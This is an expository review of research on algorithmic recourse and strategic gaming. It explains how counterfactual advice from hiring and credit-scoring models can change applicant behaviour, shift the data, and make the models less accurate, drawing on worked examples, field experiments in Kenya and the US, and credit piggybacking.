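# Algorithmic recourse and strategic gaming: how advice on changing a decision alters the data and the model behind it

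## What recourse is and how it can change the model it explains

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person rejected by a statistical model could change to reverse the decision. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and employers, insurers and universities use them to sort applications. A refused borrower is likely to ask what led to the rejection and what to do about it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on the subject, organizes the field around these two questions.

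The usual form of the advice comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have approved it on £45,000. This form appealed partly because a lender can give such a statement without disclosing how its model works. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) then defined recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a "fixed model". Later authors mostly use "recourse" to mean the advice itself.

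Both papers describe one person facing one model. A large employer may advise thousands of people, and if enough of them act, next year's applicants no longer resemble those in the model's training data. The employer then refits the model or raises the passing score, and people who followed its advice exactly can be rejected again.

### One rejected applicant

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) illustrates most of the problem with a small example. A firm uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. In its past data, good candidates tended either to hold a master's degree in software engineering or to be self-taught programmers who were active on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The firm rejects an applicant who has neither. It could advise her to earn the degree, or to become more active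 on GitHub by making regular commits (saved changes to code).

The degree is a cause feature because studying for it helps produce the skill that the firm wants to predict. GitHub activity is an effect feature, a sign that somebody can already program. It is easy to fake, because tools can generate commits every day without anyone writing useful code.

The firm's data may not be enough to determine which way the causation runs. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses a very similar hiring example and leaves open whether being skilled leads people to contribute to open-source projects or contributing makes them skilled. Contributing more produces better engineers only in the second case. The running example here assumes the first.

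### The cheapest change that flips the decision

Let x be the features the firm has recorded about an applicant. The model's score, h(x), estimates the probability that a person with those features is qualified. The firm sets a cutoff t, and the classifier is the rule that accepts an applicant whenever h(x) ≥ t. Suppose t is 0.6 and the model gives 0.2 to people with neither feature and 0.8 to people with either one. The applicant scores 0.2, which is below the cutoff.

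A counterfactual explanation is the solution to a small optimisation problem:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ such that h(x′) ≥ t

Here x′ is an altered set of features and c(x, x′) is the cost of getting from x to x′. Wachter and colleagues used a distance between the two sets of numbers as a stand-in for effort. If cost is measured in weeks of work, a degree might take eighty and a respectable GitHub record ten, so the applicant would be advised to build the GitHub record. Nothing in the problem measures whether the applicant becomes a better engineer, so the advice will tend to be to change an effect feature that is easy to alter.

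Without further limits, the formula's advice could also be to become ten years younger. Ustun and colleagues ruled this out by restricting x′ to actionable changes. Immutable features such as age must stay fixed, and some others can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) is an example of current work that uses the same two restrictions. If the search shows that no permitted change reaches the cutoff, the model offers this person no recourse. A change can count as actionable and still be unrealistic, such as raising her income from $50,000 to $1 million.

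The counterfactual solution x′ describes a state, "active on GitHub", without giving a plan for reaching it. She might write code for ten weeks or run a script for an afternoon, and the firm would record the same number. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) therefore separates explanations of a decision from recommended actions. Recommending an action takes more knowledge, because the adviser needs a causal model of what else changes when the person acts.

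### Gaming and improvement

Gaming raises the score without changing the quality behind it, while improvement raises the quality itself. Running the script is gaming, whereas earning the degree is improvement if the course teaches something. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a borrower who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise her credit score, which does not improve her ability to repay.

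These definitions classify an action by its effect, whatever the person's motives. A person can therefore game a model without intending to cheat, despite what the word suggests. Suppose the firm tells the applicant that more regular commits would have got her an interview, and she spends ten weeks committing small edits by hand. If her skill has not changed by the end, she has gamed the model, even though she followed the firm's advice in good faith. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the label often carries a moral judgement, usually made from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. They also cite an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a rule that governs them.

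### The loop

With many applicants, advice of this kind sets off a sequence:

1. The firm scores its applicants and rejects those below the cutoff.
2. It tells the rejected applicants what would have changed the decision.
3. Some of them carry out the advice. Their share is the uptake.
4. The population that applies next time has different features, and perhaps different skills.
5. The firm refits the model on newer data, or keeps the model and moves the cutoff.
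6. It decides on the new applications, including those from people who followed the advice.

Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate this order with a simple simulated classifier. A random group of people acts on the advice, which changes the data. Retraining then shifts the decision boundary, and the cycle repeats. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that the new boundary also changes the outcome for people who received no advice.

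Step 5 can cause harm even if the firm never retrains the model. If the firm has a fixed number of interviews to give, it must raise the cutoff when more people score above the old one. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) models this case, in which the advice fails even though the scoring model never changes.

The loop breaks the assumption that the model stays fixed while people act. Wachter and colleagues were fairly open that their advice rests on the current model and tells a person how "to possibly receive" the decision she wants. Ustun and colleagues went further, proposing to add a list of changes to the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse. They held that anyone who received the list would know exactly what to change to get credit later, but this is true only as long as the lender keeps the model. Eight years later, Jabbari still describes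 a fixed decision rule as a central assumption in computing recourse.

### Who applies, and what their features signify

A distribution shift is a difference between the data the firm used to train its model and the data the model now receives. It can take two forms, and the distinction is important for recourse. In covariate shift, the mix of features among applicants, P(X), changes, but the probability of being qualified given those features, P(Y|X), does not. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes.

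An invented example shows the difference. Of 1,000 applicants, none has both a degree and an active GitHub record. In the first scenario, 200 of those who have neither go on to earn a degree, and the course helps them as much as it helped earlier students. In the second, 200 of them run the script instead.

| Qualified applicants in each group | Neither feature | Degree | Active on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
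| Before any advice | 120 of 600 (20%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| After 200 earn a degree | 80 of 400 (20%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| After 200 run the script | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

When people earn degrees, the groups change size, which shifts P(X), but the percentage of qualified people in each group, P(Y|X), stays the same. The old scores are therefore still right, and the number of qualified applicants rises from 440 to 560. When people run the script, the groups change size by just as much, but only 40 of the 200 newcomers to the group with active GitHub records are qualified. The chance that someone in that group is qualified falls from 80% to 50%, and the total number of qualified applicants stays at 440.

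The firm's cutoff is 0.6, so a model refitted to the last row rejects everyone whose application depends on their GitHub record, including the 160 capable programmers who built their records honestly and never needed advice.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this contrast. If a model uses only non-causal features, people's responses to it can shift both P(X) and P(Y|X), because each person carries her old label to her new position. With only causal features, P(X) alone shifts. (König and colleagues report the result with the two cases swapped when they review earlier work, though their own theorems agree with the original.)

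The second half of the result assumes that the causal features are independent of any unrecorded traits that also affect the outcome. In the table, this means assuming that the 200 new graduates are no less able, in ways the firm cannot see, than earlier graduates. People who take a degree because a model has just rejected them might well differ. Advice on causes is therefore safer than advice on effects, but not always safe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that alter their own data, treats P(Y|X) as something recourse is meant to leave unchanged, and notes that researchers have found cases where recourse changes it.

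### Shift from outside, and shift from the advice

Models go out of date for reasons unrelated to recourse. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives two examples from lending. A model that rates people by income slowly fails as wages rise across an economy. A sudden change in the economy or in loan policy can also alter what an applicant's record indicates about her. Altmeyer and colleagues call such shifts exogenous. Recourse-induced shift is what they call endogenous, because people cause it by acting on the advice they receive.

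The early evidence that advice is fragile concerns outside events. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for everyone it rejected, and then trained a second model with identical settings on a later or corrected dataset. They counted how many of those people the second model would still reject after they had carried out the advice in full. They tested six types of model on three pairs of datasets: American bail records from 1978 and 1980, pupils' results from schools in Jordan and in Kuwait, and a German credit dataset before and after its errors were corrected.

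Updating the model invalidated anywhere from 0% to 100% of the advice. On the bail data, logistic regression was 94% accurate in the first round and 95.4% in the second, yet the update invalidated more than 96% of the advice from both methods tested. For gradient-boosted trees on the same data, the figure was below 1%. For a support vector machine on the credit data, the update invalidated all of the advice from one method and none from the other. Advice built on a causal model of the credit data did no better overall, with failure rates from 0% for logistic regression to 96% for random forests.

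The school comparison deserves little weight, since it has fewer than 130 pupils in each group and a school would not update its model by switching to data from another country. The bail result deserves more weight because two years' drift and a routine refit were enough to produce it, and the problem did not show in the accuracy figures.

Rawal and colleagues' explanation is that the smallest change that flips a decision puts a person only just past the boundary, so a small movement of the boundary can put her back on the wrong side. They prove that advice asking for a smaller change is more likely to fail, assuming that the model's movements average out to zero. For a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ towards the accepted side, they calculate the probability of failure as 1 − e^(−ρδ), where a larger ρ means that the advice stops closer to the boundary. The formula depends on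 a stylised account of how the search for a counterfactual ends, so its exact values should not be taken too seriously. But advice asking for smaller changes does seem more likely to fail, which is awkward for the field because most methods try to find the smallest change.

In these experiments, nobody had acted on the advice before the second model was introduced. Recourse-induced shift, the change in the data caused by people following the advice, is a separate problem. A rise in wages may or may not affect the part of the data where advised applicants end up. Advice is designed to move people there, so it affects that part directly, and the effect grows as more people follow it. In the invented figures above, the first 100 people who run the script lower the qualified share of GitHub users from 80% to exactly 60%. A refitted model would still accept them all, but if one more person ran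 the script, it would accept none of them. König and colleagues use the term "performative validity" for whether advice still works after the model is refitted on data that the advice has changed.

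## How people respond when they learn what the model rewards

In the invented hiring example, 200 rejected applicants ran the script. The damage to the hiring model depended on that number, but the example included no reason for it to be 200 rather than 20 or all 600. Researchers usually derive such numbers from a behavioral model in which each person weighs the benefit of acceptance against the effort or expense of changing her features. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard form of this model.

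### The publish-and-respond game

Hardt and colleagues begin with an example from school admissions. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who know the school uses this number can buy books that nobody reads.

The formal version is a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible set of features either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has the original features x and chooses which features y to present. Moving from x to y costs c(x, y), so Contestant ends up with

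f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance raises the first term from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. Contestant therefore finds the y with the lowest cost among those Jury accepts, and moves there if that cost is less than 2. If the cost is higher, or if Jury already accepts x, Contestant stays at x. Game theorists call this choice a best response.

Jury aims for f(y), its decision on the changed features, to match the correct label of the original features x. A family that buys unread books can change the school's decision, but no response can change the correct label in this model, so every response counts as gaming.

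Jury commits to a rule first and can choose it with the responses in mind. How hard it is to find a good rule depends on the costs of those responses. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for "separable" costs, where, roughly, each state is assigned a number and the cost of a move is the difference between two of these numbers. Books fit this description, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it classified more accurately than a standard support vector machine even with only a little gaming and a somewhat wrong cost function. However, they had to supply the spammers' costs themselves.

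### One feature and a cutoff

Suppose the firm looks only at how many weeks of regular commits an applicant has on GitHub, and interviews anyone with at least 10. Each additional week of commits costs her k weeks of effort, and an interview is worth b weeks of effort to her. If she has x weeks already, she needs 10 − x more, and she makes the change if

k(10 − x) < b

Let k be 1 and b be 6. An applicant with 7 weeks adds 3 and gets the interview. An applicant with 2 weeks would have to add 8, which is more than the interview is worth to her, so she does nothing. Everyone who starts above 4 and below 10 moves to exactly 10, and everyone else stays where they were. The firm will see a cluster of applicants at its cutoff and a gap below it.

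The band of people who move is b/k wide. If a script reduces k to 0.1, the band widens from 6 weeks to 60 and includes everybody below the cutoff, even people who have never written any code.

With k back at 1, the firm could protect itself by raising the cutoff to 16. Anyone who really had 10 weeks or more can reach 16 with at most six weeks' effort, while anyone who had fewer would need more effort than the interview is worth. The firm then interviews the same people it would have interviewed if nobody had responded. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that such a shift works for any linear score when changing each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit. But the higher cutoff makes capable applicants do more work. Someone with 11 weeks of real work has to add 5 more to get an interview that the old rule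 would have given her without them.

The repair also requires b and k to be the same for everyone. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) make a related point in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, that if everyone finds gaming equally easy, a linear score without a cutoff predicts as well as before because everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount. When people differ, predictions become less accurate, because a 16-week record could belong to a committed programmer or to someone quick with scripts, and the firm cannot tell which.

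When a model uses several features, a person also has to choose which to change. In Shrivastava and colleagues' linear model, she puts all her effort into the one feature that raises her score most per unit of effort. Suppose the score is linear and either an 80-week degree or 10 weeks of commits would raise it by 0.4. Each week of study then adds 0.005, and each week of commits adds 0.04. If she would spend up to six weeks to get an interview, she could raise her score by 0.24 through commits but only 0.03 through study. Nobody in this model would study, and anyone scoring between 0.36 and the cutoff of 0.6 would make commits.

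### What advice changes

Someone trying to game a model has to learn its rule and then find the easiest way to satisfy it. This can take a lot of work without access to the model. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of the 2020 paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) retell a press report about a fraudster who targeted a lender that scored people on their phone use. He studied its approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, before he took $30,000 in one day.

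Recourse makes this search unnecessary because the counterfactual explanation x′ solves the same minimisation problem as the accepted y that is easiest to reach in Hardt and colleagues' game. By providing x′, the firm does the difficult part of the best response, and the applicant only has to decide whether the change is worth making.

People who learn what the model rewards may start to game it when they would otherwise have done nothing or responded differently. An applicant who does not know that the firm counts commits might give up, or she might take a programming course, reasonably assuming that employers want skill. Once the firm tells her that ten weeks of commits would have been enough, the course looks like a poor use of her time. A counterfactual explanation reveals much less than a published formula because it describes only one profile the model would accept, but that profile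 is the most useful one to her.

The two settings also differ in the cost c, which is Contestant's true cost of a move in the game but the adviser's estimate in recourse. Two people with the same recorded features usually get the same advice, even if one has a free summer and the other has two jobs. If the estimate is wrong for someone, they may ignore the advice or find an easier way to produce the same number, such as the script.

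The game and recourse also differ in timing. Contestant moves before Jury decides anything, whereas the firm gives recourse to people it has already rejected. Someone who narrowly passed gets no advice and has no reason to change. Because the firm chooses which changes to recommend, it can take into account how people will respond.

### Why the firm needs to know causes

Hardt and colleagues fixed the right answer in advance, so their model cannot represent an applicant who takes the course and becomes a better programmer. Miller and colleagues can represent her because they treat a person's response as an intervention in a causal model. They compare the average outcome before and after people respond to the classifier. If the average is higher afterward, they say that the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise that it encourages gaming. In the language of medical trials, the classifier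 is a treatment and improvement is its average effect on the people exposed to it.

One might expect a simple test to follow, in which a model that scores people on causes encourages improvement and a model that scores them on effects encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues show that this test can fail. In their counterexample, a feature X causes the outcome Y, and Y in turn causes a second feature Z. The classifier looks only at Z. Read X as hours of serious practice, Y as skill and Z as GitHub activity. People can change X and Z by amounts a₁ and a₂, at a cost of

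½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²)

The term C₁₂ measures how the two changes interact. Under the example's assumptions, people change X by −C₁₂ and Z by C₁₁, and average skill changes by −C₁₂.

For example, if C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is 0, people raise their GitHub activity by 1 and practise no more than before, which is gaming. Now suppose that practice and commits go together, as on a course where students publish their homework. With C₁₁ = 1.25, C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = −0.5, people raise GitHub activity by 1.25 and practice by 0.5, and skill rises by 0.5 even though the classifier ignores practice. If practice and commits compete for the same time, C₁₂ is positive. With C₁₂ = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, skill falls by 0.5 because people practise less to make time for GitHub activity.

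A firm that wants its rule to encourage improvement therefore needs to know what causes skill and how hard each change is for people to make. Intuition is a poor guide to what causes skill. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding punctuality does not make workers more productive, although it might seem likely to. They also prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure that connects the variables. In the extreme case where people can change only one feature, a rule can lead them to improve only if that feature affects the outcome. Anyone who could always find a rule that works, or establish that none exists, could therefore also test whether the feature is a cause.

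The theorem is about rules, but advice raises the same difficulty. The firm would need an experiment or strong outside knowledge to tell whether following its advice will make an applicant better at the job.

### Gaming and improving at once

A single action can both improve a person's qualifications and game the model. Ten weeks of hurried code commits may teach a beginner something, though less than the record suggests. Shrivastava and colleagues model this without sorting features into causes and effects. They assume that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same after people change their features. Under this assumption, if 60% of past applicants with certain features were qualified, anyone who acquires those features has a 60% chance of being qualified too.

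If 100 rejected applicants with a score of 0.2 all do what it takes to reach 0.6, and 20 of them were already qualified, then 20 are still qualified afterwards in Hardt and colleagues' model. In Shrivastava and colleagues' model, each of the other 80 has a chance of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or one half, of becoming qualified. On average, 60 end up qualified, and the other 40 have higher scores but remain unqualified.

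The best cutoff also changes. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that when there is one feature, and the chance of being qualified rises steadily with it, the most accurate cutoff lies between the ordinary one and the one that treats every response as gaming. In the GitHub example, it would be between 10 and 16 weeks. The firm can be less strict than if every response were gaming, because some of the people who do more to reach the cutoff now deserve to pass.

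All of this rests on the generous assumption that P(Y|X) does not change when people respond, which rules out concept shift. The assumption would give the applicants who ran the script an 80% chance of being qualified, when in that example their chance was still 20%. It suits features that cause qualification, such as the degree, much better than features that result from it, such as the GitHub record. Shrivastava and colleagues' model and Hardt and colleagues' model are best read as the two ends of a range, and where a given piece of advice falls in that range is an empirical question.

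### Phone users in Kenya

The most detailed field evidence on how people respond to a disclosed rule comes from Björkegren and colleagues, who ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app records how people use their phones and a model turns the data into a credit score. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so their app paid cash rewards instead. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use and gave each participant a new challenge every week.

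In the early weeks, some participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed the researchers how people normally used their phones. Others could earn money by changing one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers estimated k, the cost of changing a feature, from how people responded to these simple challenges.

Some features were much easier to change than others. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to money as the number of people they called during working hours, although the estimate for texts was imprecise. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and simple counts were easier to change than measures of variability. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained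 only a little of this difference, as skilled participants found it about 9% easier. By the argument about b and k above, gaming harms accuracy because of differences like these.

The later challenges resembled a real scoring system. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly varied the scoring rule and how much participants knew about it. The rule was either a standard regression or a "strategy-robust" version that took the estimated costs into account when setting its weights. Some participants saw only the goal, while others also saw the formula and had sliders for working out what different behaviour would earn them. One formula in the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the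 evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

People who saw only the goal mostly guessed wrong. Across all the challenges, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who saw the formula. Most of the individual estimates were too noisy to be statistically significant. Significant changes in the rewarded direction made up 14.0% of all estimates for people who saw only the goal and 16.7% for those who saw the formula, while significant changes in the wrong direction fell from 21.1% to 3.5%. Knowing the rule seems to have prevented much misdirected effort, but it is less clear how much new effort it produced.

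It was still enough to make the predictions worse. The researchers measured the typical gap between what the rule paid each person and what they had wanted to pay someone with her characteristics:

| Typical error per payment | People saw only the goal | People saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rules | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules increased the error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one increased it by 9.3%. When the formula was disclosed, the robust rules did significantly better than the standard ones across all challenges combined. For the income challenge alone, where each group supplied fewer than a hundred weeks of data, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

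The experiment also tested the best-response model, with mixed results. After fitting their cost estimates, Björkegren and colleagues used the model to predict how the disclosed rules would perform. For the robust rules, it predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the standard rules, it predicted $7.78, far above the observed $4.64. People did change their behaviour to suit these easily gamed rules, but this did much less damage than predicted.

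The experiment's design limits what it can show about recourse. Everyone under the same rule saw the same formula, whereas recourse would have told each person what to change from her own starting point. Rewards rose gradually, so there was no cutoff to cross. The stakes were a few dollars a week, about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya but far below the value of a job or a mortgage. Making an extra phone call does not turn someone into a high earner, so the experiment could measure gaming but not improvement.

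### Borrowers who could see their credit score

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports improvement in a US experiment covering more than 400,000 people with student loans. The FICO score, produced by the company Fair Isaac, is a widely used measure of how likely an American borrower is to repay. The treatment group received messages telling them that they could look up their own score. They made significantly fewer late payments than the control group, and their scores rose.

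Paying on time raises a credit score, and it is also very close to what lenders want the score to predict. These borrowers raised their scores by repaying better rather than by finding an easier substitute, so the higher scores were probably mostly deserved.

Disclosure may have led to gaming in Kenya and improvement in the United States because the two groups learned different things. The Kenyans saw the weights on behaviours that have little to do with being a high earner. The American borrowers learned their scores, but not which changes would raise them fastest. A person who knows only that her score is low may well fall back on the obvious remedy, which in this case is a good one. The messages may also have worked partly as reminders that a payment was due. Recourse would have given these borrowers more specific advice, and if the easiest change was to open another card account, the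 result might have been different.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

American credit scoring also provides a case of gaming that became a business. A cardholder can add an "authorised user" to her account, who may use the card without being legally liable for the charges. In *Credit Where None is Due?*, a Federal Reserve study, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) trace the gaming to a rule with a different purpose. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders who assess a person's credit history to consider accounts on which she is her spouse's authorised user. But card companies generally report all authorised users to the credit bureaus without marking which are spouses. Avery and colleagues explain that model builders therefore cannot tell spouses from other authorised users and in effect have to treat them alike.

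A person with a poor credit record could cheaply raise her score by paying to become an authorised user on a stranger's well-kept account, because that account's history would count towards it. This practice became known as piggybacking. It does not change the buyer's ability to repay, since the good payment record belongs to somebody else. Canner, Brevoort and Avery (2013) note in *Credit Where None Is Due?* that piggybacking may help people get credit they would not otherwise have qualified for.

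Fair Isaac first responded by leaving authorised-user accounts out of FICO 08, a new version of its model. This removed the piggybackers' advantage, but it also removed the feature for people who were legitimate authorised users. American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes* describes spouses and children who could no longer build credit this way. One executive suggested that they open joint accounts instead, or show that they paid their rent and phone bills on time. These spouses and children were harmed by other people's gaming, like the 160 capable programmers in the hiring example who lost their interviews because others had run a script.

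Lenders then complained that using FICO 08 would make it harder for them to comply with Regulation B. According to Consumerism Commentary, a personal-finance blog, Fair Isaac put the accounts back into the formula and said it had found a way to reduce the effect of piggybacking, but kept the method secret.

Companies that sold places on other people's accounts had worked out what the score rewarded and had a commercial reason to publicise it. The buyers did not learn this route from a lender's explanation. Some credit-repair firms refused to offer the service, and the head of one called it fraudulent. A lender that gave counterfactual explanations based on the same model could have recommended the same change, unless it had ruled out new authorised-user accounts as an action.

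### How many people would follow the advice

None of these cases shows people following individual counterfactual advice from a model in use, and few studies do. Researchers who run simulations, which make up much of the recourse literature, therefore have to assume how many people follow the advice and how fully. In the experiments described earlier, Altmeyer and colleagues simulated a random group of people acting on the advice, while Rawal and colleagues assumed that everyone followed it in full.

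Hardt and colleagues' model estimates uptake in a more principled way, as the share of people for whom the benefit exceeds the cost. This estimate is only as accurate as the costs used to calculate it. Björkegren and colleagues tested how well people can guess these costs by asking 171 respondents, including researchers with PhDs in related fields and staff of the centre that ran the study, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The correlation between the costs implied by their predictions and those measured in the experiment was 0.30. Respondents generally expected behaviour to be easier to change than it was. Researchers who design recourse methods normally choose their cost functions without even a survey of this kind, and if they make the same mistake, their simulations will overestimate how many people change their behaviour.

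A lender that already advises applicants on how to change a decision could measure whether they follow the advice by comparing it with what they submit when they reapply. Finding out whether they had become more likely to repay would take longer, because the lender would have to accept them, including some whom a refitted model would turn down, and wait to see whether they repaid.

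## Why following the advice can make an unchanged model less accurate

A firm's error rate can rise even if it never retrains its model or moves its cutoff, because the people it judges have changed. In the invented hiring example, the firm accepts anyone with a degree or an active GitHub record. Before any advice, it makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. It rejects 120 capable people who have neither feature and accepts 80 unqualified people who have one of them. After 200 rejected applicants run the script, the same rule wrongly rejects 80 people and wrongly accepts 240, so the error rate rises from 20% to 32%.

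If the 200 earn degrees instead, the rule wrongly rejects 80 people and wrongly accepts 120. The error rate stays at 20%, even though more applicants are now qualified. So real improvement does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) proved in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that, under assumptions common in the recourse literature, it makes the model less accurate.

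### Comparing the error rate with and without recourse

The comparison uses a classifier's risk, which is its average loss. If every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the risk is simply the error rate. Without recourse, people arrive with features X₀ and an outcome Y (qualified or not), which follow a distribution P. The risk of a classifier f is

R_P(f) = average of loss(f(X₀), Y) under P

With recourse, some rejected people change their features from X₀ to X before the final decision. This produces a new distribution Q, and the risk of the same classifier becomes

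R_Q(f) = average of loss(f(X), Y) under Q

Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful if R_Q is larger than R_P and beneficial if it is smaller.

The effect on accuracy depends on what happens to people's outcomes when their features change, and Fokkema and colleagues study two extremes. In the compliant case, a person who moves to X acquires the same chance of being qualified as the people who were already there. Shrivastava and colleagues made much the same assumption. In the defiant case, her chance stays what it was at X₀, which is pure gaming in the sense used here, though Fokkema and colleagues avoid that word because it suggests bad faith. Most real responses probably fall between the two, and the results for such mixtures are weighted averages of the results for the extremes.

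### Why mistakes increase in both cases

Suppose the firm has the most accurate classifier possible for its original applicants. It accepts a person when her chance of being qualified is at least 50%. (The 60% cutoff in the hiring example was stricter than accuracy alone requires.) A person at the decision boundary between rejection and acceptance has exactly a 50% chance of being qualified.

Rawal and colleagues observed that the easiest change takes people barely past the model's decision boundary. If each further step takes more effort, the easiest change stops where the path crosses the boundary.

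Suppose a rejected person has a probability p, below one half, of being qualified. Rejecting her is a mistake with probability p. Once she has followed the advice, the firm accepts her, which is a mistake if she is unqualified.

| | Chance of a mistake before | Chance of a mistake after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | p | ½ | ½ − p |
| Defiant | p | 1 − p | 1 − 2p |

Both increases are positive for every p below one half. The total rise in the error rate is the sum of these increases over everyone who follows the advice, so the classifier becomes less accurate if anyone follows it. The rise in the compliant case is always half the rise in the defiant case. For example, if 100 rejected people each have a 20% chance of being qualified, rejecting them all produces 20 mistakes on average. Accepting them after they follow the advice produces an average of 50 mistakes if their chances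 improve to one half (the compliant case) and 80 if their chances do not change (the defiant case).

The defiant result is unsurprising because the firm is accepting people it was right to doubt. In the compliant case, the firm was fairly sure about the people it rejected, and the advice moves them to the decision boundary, where it is least sure.

### An example with two test scores

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the result with two equally large groups, qualified and unqualified people. Each person has two features, which could be scores on two tests. Qualified people average 1 on each test and unqualified people average −1. Within each group, the scores are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The most accurate rule accepts anyone whose two scores add up to at least zero.

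The total averages 2 for qualified people and −2 for unqualified people, with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The share of each group on the wrong side of zero is therefore Φ(−2/√3) ≈ 12.4%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If every rejected person follows the advice, the results per 1,000 people are:

| | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Error rate |
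|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 62 | 62 | 12% |
| Recourse, compliant | 0 | 312 | 31% |
| Recourse, defiant | 0 | 500 | 50% |

The rule originally rejects 500 people, of whom 438 are unqualified, and mistakenly accepts 62 other unqualified people. Once the rejected people follow the advice, the firm accepts everybody, so its model no longer separates qualified people from unqualified ones. In the compliant case, moving to the boundary leaves 250 of the 500 unqualified, so the firm accepts 312 unqualified people in total. In the defiant case, all 438 remain unqualified, and the total is 500.

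Full uptake is an extreme assumption. If every rejected person is equally likely to act, the increase is proportional to uptake, so 20% uptake would raise the error rate in the compliant case to about 16%. The increase also depends on who acts. In the compliant case, someone who starts with a 45% chance adds 0.05 expected mistakes, while someone who starts at 5% adds 0.45. In the best-response model, the people closest to acceptance are the ones who act, and each adds the fewest expected mistakes.

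An imperfect classifier can also become less accurate when people follow its advice. In the defiant case, the error rate rises whenever more than half of the people who follow the advice are unqualified. In the compliant case, it rises if that share exceeds one half by a margin large enough to cover how far people's true chances of being qualified at the model's boundary differ from 50%. A reasonably accurate model will usually meet these conditions. Fokkema and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, a loss that many models minimise in training. With that loss, the compliant and defiant cases give the same result, because a prediction of 50% incurs the same loss whichever outcome occurs.

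### What the experiments found

Fokkema and colleagues then tested ten classifiers on three artificial datasets, assuming the compliant case and full uptake. On two of the datasets, every classifier became less accurate. On the Moons data, which form two interlocking half-circles, the error rate of logistic regression rose from 0.13 to 0.32, and that of one neural network rose from 0.03 to 0.26.

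The third dataset, Circles, has an inner ring of qualified people and an outer ring of unqualified people. Most classifiers had a higher average error after recourse, though the increase was often smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The error of logistic regression, however, fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, which cuts through both rings and classifies people no better than random guessing. When rejected people in the outer ring move to the nearest point on this line, many land inside the inner ring, where most people are qualified. Neither step of the argument applies here, because the original rejections were unreliable and people at the boundary had a much better than even chance of being qualified.

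For real data, Fokkema and colleagues used the Census Income dataset, where the favourable outcome is a high income, and two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Credit. Nobody in these datasets had acted on advice, so there were no later outcomes to observe. The researchers therefore trained a separate reference model on records they had set aside, and used its probabilities to draw a new outcome for each person after the advised changes. The results again assume the compliant case, and also depend on the reference model being accurate for combinations of features that may be rare in the data.

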